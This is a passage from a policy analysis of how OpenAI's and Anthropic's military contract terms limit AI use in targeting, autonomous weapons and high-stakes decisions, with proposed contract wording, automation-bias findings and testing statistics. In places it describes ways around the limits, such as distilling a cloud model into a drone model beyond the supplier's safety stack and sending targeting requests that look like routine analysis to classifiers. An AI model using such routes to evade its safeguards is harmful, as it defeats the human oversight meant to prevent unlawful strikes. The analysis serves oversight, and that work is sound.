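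These are good reasons to regulate recommendations, but they do not show that "direct" includes recommending. Drafters who want to cover influence can use plainer words. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, for example, refers to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. If "direct" meant all of that, OpenAI's red line would forbid much of the intelligence work that its contract was written to allow.

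The best reading of "directing" is therefore choosing the target or assigning the weapon. This still leaves a gap, because the limits apply only to autonomous weapons. Suppose a model picks coordinates and sends them to an ordinary cruise missile, with no person involved. The missile alone is not an autonomous weapon because it doesn't select the target, but the model and the missile together select and attack a target without an operator. Just Security expects this problem to grow, since autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon.

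A contract can deal with both the verb and the gap in one definition:

> The Model "directs" a weapon if its output selects a target or search area, assigns a weapon to a target, or changes any of these choices, and no authorised person approves the choice before the weapon acts on it. "Weapon system" includes any software that sends the weapon instructions, wherever that software runs.

Under this definition the word "independently" is unnecessary, because any use a human approves already falls outside the limit. The contract therefore has to define approval carefully. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

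### Seven uses compared

Anthropic's exception, as reproduced in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". It does not use the word "direct", and the company objected to its models being used to "power" these weapons.

The table below compares that exception with OpenAI's two texts. In the table, "direct" means choosing a target or search area, or assigning a weapon. OpenAI's contract sentence is assumed to apply where the Department's approval of a particular weapon requires an operator to choose the targets.

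| Use of the model | OpenAI's red line | OpenAI's contract sentence | Anthropic's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising drone video | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ranking targets for an officer to choose from | Allowed, unless "direct" includes shaping the choice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drafting a strike order for an officer to approve | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Turning a spoken order into routes for a swarm that chooses its own targets | Forbidden if the model picks the search area | Probably allowed | Unclear |
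| Dividing approved targets among drones that attack nothing else | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing a drone's target after launch, with no new approval | Forbidden | Forbidden only if policy requires an operator to choose that drone's targets | Forbidden |
| Writing code for an onboard seeker that selects targets | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, subject to testing | Unclear |

The strike order is allowed only because an officer has to approve it. Some software sends a message automatically unless someone objects within a set time. If a strike order were sent that way, the model's draft could become the order without anybody reading it. The contract's drafter should therefore require an officer to actively approve the order.

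Whether the model is directing the swarm depends largely on how specific the spoken order is. If an officer says, "Search the valley north of the river for tanks," the officer has chosen the area and the type of target, and the model might only plot safe routes. If the order is "Find their armour and destroy it," the model has to choose where to send the drones, which determines which tanks they are likely to meet. OpenAI's red line should forbid the model from making that choice. The Department could answer that the contract still permits it, since an officer's order started the process and the model did not act "independently".

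Anthropic's position on the swarm is less clear. The drones are fully autonomous weapons by its definition, but a model that only plots their routes may not be powering them. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the company wanted a promise that the military would not use Claude "in weapons that can identify and fire on targets". A route planner outside the drone is arguably not "in" the weapon, even though the drones need it to carry out the mission.

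All the limits allow a model to divide approved targets among drones, although this looks like the most direct use in the table because the model assigns each weapon its target. An operator has selected the targets and the drones attack nothing else, so they are semi-autonomous weapons. They would no longer be semi-autonomous if a drone whose target had disappeared could select a substitute.

The texts differ most clearly when a drone's target changes in flight. Suppose an operator launches a drone at a radar, another weapon destroys the radar first, and a model sends the drone to attack a nearby truck instead. The red line forbids this. The contract forbids it if the Department approved the drone only for targets an operator has selected, but not if senior officials approved it to find its own targets. If an officer confirms the truck as the new target over the radio, every text allows the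 attack.

A model that writes seeker code finishes its work long before anyone fires the weapon, so it directs nothing during the attack, although its code may determine what the weapon hits. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies still prohibited developing weapons, but its published 2026 contract language does not specify whether any such rule applies. The Department might also argue that software written by AI is not "use of AI in" the weapon, so the contract's sentence on testing does not apply, though the directive would still require the weapon to be tested.

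The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic opposed developing autonomous weapons as well as deploying them. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that the company sought assurances covering the "development or deployment" of autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and control. But Amodei's offer of joint research on reliability suggests that the company did not oppose all development. A contract should state whether its limits cover writing code for these weapons, especially as the Department may already use AI to write military software. CSIS considers this possible for Maven but found no public confirmation.

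### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI's argument that fully autonomous weapons need edge deployment has a sound military basis. A weapon that relies on a distant data centre to recognise its target is useless once the link fails, and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that someone could easily cut that link.

Armies want the software on board so that weapons can keep working without a radio link. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can operate where radio control is impossible, and the drone can reportedly select and attack targets with its own sensors and software. Just Security reports that drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal, although operators had selected the final target groups. Cloud-only terms would keep OpenAI's models out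 of a weapon like the V2U.

The directive's definition does not depend on where the computer is. A weapon that gets its targets from a computer in a data centre still attacks without an operator choosing them. It is autonomous while connected, even if it stops working when it loses its link. The exemption for "networked defense" implies that some autonomous weapons will rely on networks, and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure.

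A drone could circle over a battlefield for forty minutes, sending a picture every ten seconds to a data centre, where a model looks for vehicles of a certain type. When the model finds one, it sends back the location, and the drone's ordinary autopilot flies the drone into the vehicle. Nobody approves the target, and the drone carries no language model. A reply that takes several seconds could be fast enough for attacking a parked truck, though it would be too slow for stopping an incoming missile.

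Anthropic rejected a cloud-only compromise for similar reasons. According to Hvylya's *A gradient not a wall*, which relies on The Atlantic's reporting, the company concluded that the distinction between cloud and edge had become "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones and other devices pass data to one another over mesh networks, which can include cloud data centres. The military will also want to keep its drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as it can. OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement hours after Anthropic rejected the compromise.

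The Department's plans give this argument some support. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wants AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of the Department's effort to link sensors with the units that fire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Department therefore already wants to build the connections a language model would need to choose targets for drones, though that does not mean it plans to let one do so.

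OpenAI is more convincing when it says that a cloud service helps it enforce its limits, since it could not easily run and update its classifiers on thousands of drones. But this helps only if a request looks like weapons control. In the example of the circling drone, the model receives a photograph and a question about trucks, and an analyst counting vehicles for a report might send the same two things.

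A contract also has to cover what happens when the drone loses its connection to the cloud model. The drone could abandon the attack, continue towards the last target the model gave it, or switch to its own software and look for another. If it continues, it is still acting on the model's choice, even though OpenAI can no longer intervene. If it switches to its own software, the model is no longer directing it but may have brought it to the area it is searching. The safest term would require the drone to break off unless a person had already approved the target.

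Engineers can also get around a cloud-only rule through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one using the larger model's answers. For example, a cloud model could label 100,000 pictures of military vehicles, and a small image-recognition program trained on those labels could run on a drone. OpenAI's model would stay in the data centre, but OpenAI's safety stack would have no control over the program on the drone.

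This example is hypothetical, but companies are already building smaller models for military use. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, an AI agent tool that the start-up EdgeRunner AI trained on military tasks, as part of a trend away from large frontier models towards smaller, custom ones. The published part of OpenAI's contract limits only "the AI System", and the Department could argue that a small model trained on that system's outputs is a separate system. A supplier that wants the limit to still apply once its technology is on the weapon should extend the clause to any model trained on its model's outputs and any targeting code its model writes.

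## Deciding which high-stakes decisions need a human, and what counts as approval

OpenAI's third red line goes beyond weapons. It rules out using the company's technology for "high-stakes automated decisions". The only example given is systems such as "social credit", in which a score for people's behaviour affects what they may do or receive. Anthropic did not ask for an equivalent limit.

The contract is narrower here, as it is on weapons. Under the sentence OpenAI published, the model may not "assume other high-stakes decisions" that a human must approve "under the same authorities", which are law, regulation and Department policy. The limit therefore applies only where one of these already requires a person's approval.

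A base commander might use a model to score the reliability of every contractor on the base, with the gate automatically turning away anyone who scores low. OpenAI's red line forbids this, since it is close to the company's own example, but the contract's sentence forbids it only if an existing rule requires a person to approve each exclusion. New kinds of decisions are the least likely to have such a rule, because nobody has had a reason to write one.

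The verb "assume" here means to take over, so a model that only recommends a decision does not assume it. The Department can still say that a person decided, even if an official approves every recommendation without reading it.

Anyone applying the sentence therefore needs a list of the decisions that rules reserve for people, and a way to tell whether a person really made them. Neither OpenAI nor the Department has published such a list.

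### Which decisions the rules reserve for people

The closest thing to an official list of high-stakes decisions that need a human was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which was still in force when OpenAI signed. It prohibited nine uses of AI in national security systems, most of them for improper purposes such as suppressing free speech. Only two clearly required a human to be involved in a decision. AI could not make the final ruling on a person's immigration status, and agencies could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

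The framework required less in other dangerous cases. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had rigorously tested it and if trained staff oversaw the estimates. An agency using AI to label someone a suspected terrorist had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight". The "or" allowed an official to oversee the system without considering each person's case.

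President Trump ended this arrangement in June 2026. He issued a memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11, which rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, which officials wrote to carry out the 2024 memorandum. He also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days.

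A reader can still build a partial list from separate texts. Besides Directive 3000.09, the main ones are the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Third Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, Executive Order 12968 of 1995 on access to classified information, and the federal statute on officer promotions. For civilian staff, the closest text is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

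| Decision | Closest rule | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Posture review: a human "in the loop" for critical actions | Yes, as a matter of policy |
| Attacking a target | Directive 3000.09: design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not for each attack |
| Deciding the status of a captured person, where it is in doubt | Geneva Convention: a "competent tribunal" | Yes, by treaty |
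| Granting a security clearance | Executive order: judgments by "appropriately trained adjudicative personnel" | Yes, in effect |
| Promoting a military officer | Statute: a selection board of at least five officers recommends | Yes, by law |
| Hiring or disciplining civilian staff | OMB: "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" | Not for each decision |

The nuclear rule is the least disputed, but it rests mainly on a policy document that a later administration can replace. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 also includes a nuclear ban.

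Target approval matters most for the contract, and it is the hardest entry to check. The directive does not require anyone to approve each attack, but other Department rules may. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, described a newly disclosed 230-page manual with procedures for identifying and approving targets, which the Department had not written for the public. The Department has also withheld its revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026, two months after OpenAI signed. The Air Force has already incorporated changes from the joint publication on targeting into its own doctrine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

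If one of these texts requires a particular officer to approve each target, the contract forbids the model from taking over that approval. To enforce the limit, OpenAI would need to see the text and show that it counts as "Department policy". That is debatable if the text is doctrine, because commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances.

The rules on detention and security clearances reserve less for people than they seem to. A person has to make the decision, but a model may supply nearly all the reasons for it. Under a 1997 Army regulation, a tribunal of three commissioned officers decides whether a captive is a prisoner of war. The tribunal does not decide whom soldiers seize, and the requirement for three officers does not prevent a model from writing the assessment they read. An adjudicator deciding on a clearance could likewise rely on a model's summary of the applicant's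 debts and foreign contacts.

### The budget office's "high-impact" category

The OMB guidance handles this problem better than OpenAI's contract does. It classes AI as "high-impact" when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an official's signature does not automatically remove it from the category.

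OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including attack or active defence that could seriously injure people, risk assessments in immigration and detention, and decisions on federal employment. For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system, assess its effects, train its operators, monitor it, and give the people affected a chance to appeal where appropriate. The agency can run limited pilots without meeting all these requirements, and its chief AI officer can waive some of them.

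However, the guidance does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these to include systems used for intelligence work or for commanding military forces, parts of weapons, and systems that handle classified information. OpenAI's agreement is for classified networks, so the guidance does not cover it. The guidance would normally cover a tool that screens job applicants on the Department's ordinary office network. In a footnote, OMB refers readers to other policies on national security systems, including Directive 3000.09, which does not address clearances or detention.

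The public cannot find these uses in agencies' annual AI inventories either, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI that is part of a national security system and AI used within the intelligence agencies.

The high-impact category may yet apply to classified systems in some form. Trump told the officials writing the new national security policy to make it as consistent as possible with OMB's guidance, "to the extent appropriate", which leaves them plenty of room to omit the military uses. Even a full extension would not add much to the list that OpenAI's contract depends on, because OMB requires suitable oversight of high-impact AI but does not require a person to approve each decision. OMB's phrase "principal basis" is more useful to a drafter because it covers a recommendation that decides the matter in practice, which "assume" probably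 does not.

### An official test of approval

The most detailed federal explanation of when human approval is genuine concerns job applications. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum from the government's personnel office (OPM), applies OMB's definition to tasks such as screening résumés. OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". An agency has to identify what actually justified the decision, not just claim that somebody reviewed the output.

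Suppose software reports that an applicant lacks a required qualification. If an official checks the applicant's documents and reaches the same conclusion, OPM treats the official's judgment as the basis for the rejection. If officials in practice approve the software's findings without checking them, the software's output is the basis, even though the procedure includes a review. Restating the software's reasons does not count as an independent review. OPM wants the output to identify the documents it is based on, and wants agencies to check samples for accuracy, particularly findings that would remove an applicant from consideration.

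The memorandum has limits even in its own field, because OPM wrote it to encourage agencies to adopt AI and agencies decide for themselves whether their reviews meet the standard. Still, its test is stricter than anything the Department has published about approving a target that an AI system proposed. A contract could apply the same test to targets by checking how long the reviewer had, what the reviewer could see, whether the reviewer could refuse, and how often reviewers refused.

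### Time

The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets. Four reviewers on duty for 24 hours work 96 hours in total, or 5,760 minutes. With 1,000 nominated targets, that is about 5.8 minutes per target.

| Targets nominated in 24 hours | Time for each, with four reviewers always on duty | Time for each, if four people work 12 hours apiece | Reviewers always on duty needed for ten minutes each |
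|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 7 |
| 5,000 | 69 seconds | 35 seconds | 35 |
| 10,000 | 35 seconds | 17 seconds | 70 |

The middle row is based on a figure in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). It cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Unless the Department added reviewers, the time available for each target at full capacity fell by four fifths.

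These averages do not show how long anybody spent on a real strike. The figure of four reviewers is an assumption, and officers may not approve every target that Maven can process. According to a source that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite, US forces announced on 11 March that they had struck 5,500 targets since the Iran campaign began. Maven's reported capacity for a single day was close to that total. Staff may also have studied many of those targets for months before the war.

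Accounts from Gaza that Israeli operators spent only seconds reviewing each target from the Lavender system are also disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says they are probably wrong and, citing later Washington Post reporting, attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, slower reviews would not have solved the problem, because the reviewers would have applied the same permissive standard.

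Staffing, nevertheless, can be measured and written into a contract. Kahn and colleagues recount that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review targets for 12 hours a day, they would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day and just under three minutes for 5,000. Some of them would have other work, so the actual time would be shorter. When a unit uses AI both to cut staff and to raise output, each change reduces the time available per approval.

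Review time is more useful as a warning sign than as a required minimum, since a reviewer can wait five minutes without thinking and then press the button. If the average review is shorter than the time a competent reviewer needs to open and read the evidence, most of the approvals cannot be independent decisions.

### Information

A reviewer needs information from outside the model to check its output against. If the model writes the summary, ranks the target and explains its choice, a reviewer who reads only those has no way to notice a mistake repeated in all three. Writing in a personal capacity in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, describes the risk that operators will "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

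A reviewer needs independent evidence, not just a link to the model's sources. US records labelled an Iranian girls' school a military facility, and a reviewer who opened them would reportedly have found the same outdated label. Recent imagery might have revealed the error. For a fixed target, the reviewer should therefore see the date of each piece of evidence and at least one recent source that the model did not use to nominate the target.

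The reviewer should also know how well the system performed in tests on similar cases. A confidence score of 90 percent means little if nobody has checked whether the system is right nine times out of ten when it gives that score.

### Authority to refuse

An approval is a decision only if the reviewer could have said no. A junior officer with formal authority to refuse has a strong reason not to use it if their commander asks for an explanation of every rejection but never of an approval.

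Software can also narrow a person's choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated drone and saw six possible actions in an emergency. AI support greyed out some of them, and in one version left only two to choose from. A targeting screen could similarly rank five ways to strike a building without offering the option not to strike.

If a reviewer does not respond to a strike request, that should count as refusal. A reviewer who falls behind then delays strikes instead of approving targets unseen, which gives the commander a reason to assign more reviewers.

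Responsibility can also lie higher in the organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who followed those instructions would be obeying orders, and better training would not fix the fault.

### A record of refusals

A unit that never refuses a nomination might have excellent software or inattentive reviewers. To tell which, someone has to find out how many of the nominations were wrong.

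Suppose an audit of 1,000 nominations finds that 50 were faulty, but the reviewers had refused only ten. They must have approved at least 40 of the faulty nominations. If they had instead refused 60, including 48 of the faulty ones, that would be good evidence that they were making decisions, even though they also refused 12 sound nominations.

Audits after real strikes are slow, and investigators may never learn what was in a destroyed building. Exercises measure reviewers' accuracy more cleanly, because the organisers can plant faulty nominations and count how many the reviewers catch. They can also vary the workload to find when reviewers start to miss errors, which would give the contract a defensible minimum review time. Planting false targets during real operations would be reckless unless the software made it impossible to send them to a weapon.

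### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues measured both, and they describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took a test in which they had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten timed rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

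In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice they could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

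When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the public followed its advice 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

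The cadets were no better than the other group at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 45 percent of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them. Some participants may have done so because they were confident in their first answer, and the experiment could not distinguish this from distrust of the AI.

Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' advantage, but the experiment does not establish it. Cadets study AI and decision-making, but they were also selected by the academy and might have different reasons from the public for taking such a task seriously. They already did much better in practice, with 77 percent correct against the public's 52 percent. In the adjusted analysis, knowing more about AI did not by itself predict fewer errors, which counts against the idea that a course on AI would be enough. One of the three researchers works at West Point, and the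 cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit.

The public sample came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, which found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to over-trust it. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a reviewer more likely to over-trust AI.

The cadets did respond to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made almost no difference. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This supports giving reviewers a system's test results, provided they have the training to use them.

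Even the cadets' error rate would matter in targeting. If a model nominated 5,000 targets in a day and 5 percent were wrong, 250 nominations would be faulty. Reviewers with the cadets' 8.3 percent error rate would approve about 21 of those, and reviewers who erred as often as the public would approve about 46. These figures are only an illustration. Real reviewers have more time and better evidence than a ten-second glimpse of an aircraft, but they may also be tired, under fire or hundreds of targets into a shift.

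Participants in the experiment were probably more careful than reviewers would be in practice, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting system normally shows the nomination first. Asking reviewers to identify the object before they see the model's label would copy the experiment's safer order but take more time. This fits research cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. An explanation from the machine can backfire if it is simplistic or hard to follow.

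Such measures are still needed as software improves. A 2016 review that they quote found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who have seen 500 correct nominations in a row have little reason to expect the next to be wrong. The total number of errors may still fall as the model improves, but the human check becomes weaker.

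Refusing can also be unsafe. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. A record of refusals should therefore include cases where a person attacked against the model's advice.

### Putting the list and the test into a contract

The simplest repair to OpenAI's sentence is to attach a list, so that the limit no longer depends on finding a rule elsewhere. The contract can then borrow OMB's "principal basis" and OPM's standard of independent review:

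> The Model's output will not be the principal basis for any decision listed in Schedule A, whether or not law or policy requires a person to make that decision. An approval counts as a person's decision only if that person has examined evidence other than the Model's output, may refuse without anyone's permission, and records the reason for the decision. If nobody approves, the decision is a refusal.

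Schedule A could start with the use of nuclear weapons, the choice of targets outside the defensive exemptions in Directive 3000.09, detention, security clearances, and the hiring, promotion or dismissal of staff. It should also list the red line's own example, which is any score of a person's general conduct that affects their rights or access to services.

The Department would probably object most to the entry on targets. An enemy missile launcher may move within minutes, and an officer who has to examine a second source could lose the chance to destroy it. The contract could let a named commander shorten the review for such targets, as long as the commander records the reason. It could also limit how many nominations the system sends each reviewer per hour, so that the Department would have to add reviewers to approve targets faster.

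## Testing a system before it is fielded

The more often a system makes mistakes, the more a human reviewer has to catch, and the Department can learn the error rate in advance only by testing. The testing language in OpenAI's contract loosely paraphrases Directive 3000.09, so anyone applying the contract needs to read the directive itself.

### What the directive's testing rule requires

The Department of Defense requires "verification and validation" as well as "test and evaluation". Verification means checking that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job commanders need. A drone could pass verification but fail validation if its specification described enemy tanks only as they look in clear weather.

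In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, troops use the system in conditions close to combat. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed into the system. For instance, every drone in a swarm might target the same truck.

Together with training and tactics, the tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

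- works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures
- completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend
- breaks off, or gets more input from the operator, if it cannot stay within those limits
- is robust enough to keep failures and their consequences to a minimum

Testing a weapon against an enemy who adapts is much harder than firing it at targets on a range. Someone has to play the enemy, watch how the weapon behaves, and try decoys, camouflage and jamming until one of them defeats it.

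The rule on limits needs its own tests. For example, if a drone is ordered to attack tanks in one valley for half an hour, testers should jam its satellite navigation so that it cannot detect when it has left the valley. They should also cut its radio link as the time runs out so that it cannot request an extension. In both cases, the drone should stop attacking. A test plan that includes only attacks the drone should carry out will not show whether it can stop.

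The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error, confusing controls and enemy deception as well as faulty code. A language model that refuses a legitimate order might also count, since the definition covers any inability to perform as intended. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

After initial operational testing, engineers have to test any later change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states", which in a simple weapon might be standby, searching, tracking and firing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order separate tests of each new or revised state. If the way the weapon moves between states has changed, the whole system may need another operational test.

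This method suits a gun or missile with a manageable number of states. It is hard to apply to a language model, because any sentence in its input can change what it does next, and there are too many possibilities to list. Engineers can reduce the problem by enclosing the model in ordinary software that accepts only a few commands from it, then testing the two together.

The directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence". It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself. A contract that only cites the directive therefore sets no threshold that a system must meet to pass testing.

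### Who does the testing, and with what staff

The military departments test their own weapons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the CDAO issues guidance on testing AI. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office, which Congress created in 1983. That office oversees the standards for operational tests and approves the test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list.

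The directive requires testing even for weapons that are not on the oversight list, but the service that wants such a weapon judges its own test plan.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Nine of ten posts were restored in cyber assessment, but only five of 19 in land warfare. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

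GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

Oversight is thinnest for fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual purchasing steps. According to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's concern that the military departments may be using fast-track purchasing to avoid operational tests. An autonomous drone bought this way could reach troops without anyone outside the purchasing service approving the test plan.

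The office may shrink further. The Department's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, but the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the 2025 reorganisation cut the budget by almost 80 percent. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total reduction.

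Outsiders can also now see less of the office's work. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covered the Department's "Responsible AI" programme. The directive requires any AI in weapons to be consistent with that programme's strategy. Of the strategy's 64 lines of work, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring. In August 2025 the Department had put the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in charge of the CDAO, so one official now oversees both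 the office promoting AI and the developmental testing of autonomous weapons.

GAO also asked ten parts of the Department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Department's principles for responsible AI, and that four had not identified any operational risks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) includes two other answers that are directly relevant to frontier models. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment.

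The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 the Department had counted, and GAO cautioned against generalising from them. The audit suggests that a supplier should ask which organisation will run the tests, and whether its staff have the tools and access they need, before relying on a promise of "rigorous" testing. It does not establish that anyone has fielded an untested weapon. The Department accepted GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on a charter for its Responsible AI council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

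The rules may also loosen. In a June letter, Senator Gallego's office (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the update to the directive shortened testing.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a contract requires testers to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure would be 0.999, and the chance of getting through *n* trials would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

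0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The answer is about 3,000 trials without a single failure. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

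A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the contract allows, still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, and so of failing this test. A supplier should therefore ask for a larger test that allows a few failures.

Few programmes could afford to do all this testing with live weapons. If each drone cost $50,000, the drones for 3,000 attacks would cost $150 million. Most trials will therefore have to be simulations. These measure the failure rate only in the simulator, so testers also need enough live flights to show that the simulator predicts what the real weapon does.

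The contract also has to define whether a trial is one picture or one flight. A drone that circles for forty minutes and sends a picture to a model every ten seconds sends 240 pictures. If the model wrongly reports a target in 1 picture in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report during the flight is about 21 percent. Consecutive pictures look alike, so errors would probably cluster and the real figure would be lower. Still, a supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1 percent per picture for a weapon with a much higher error rate per flight.

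Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, five or six of the 5,500 targets that US forces had struck in Iran by 11 March would have been wrong targets.

### When the model or the battlefield changes

The calculation is valid only if each trial provides new evidence and the trials resemble what the weapon will meet in war. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, they have 3,000 results. But for a fault that depends on the scenario, such as one caused by low sun behind the target, they have closer to 30 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

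A move to new terrain can have a similar effect, even if the weapon itself is unchanged. Suppose 2,850 of the trials took place in open country and 150 in towns, all without failure. If the fighting then moves into towns, only the 150 are directly relevant, and they rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 50. That limit is twenty times higher than the one in the test report.

The enemy can also change what the weapon sees. A paint pattern that makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher might turn up only once in 1,000 random trials, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every bus in a city. The failure rate from random trials does not measure this risk, so the contract should require a separate test in which a skilled team searches for such weaknesses.

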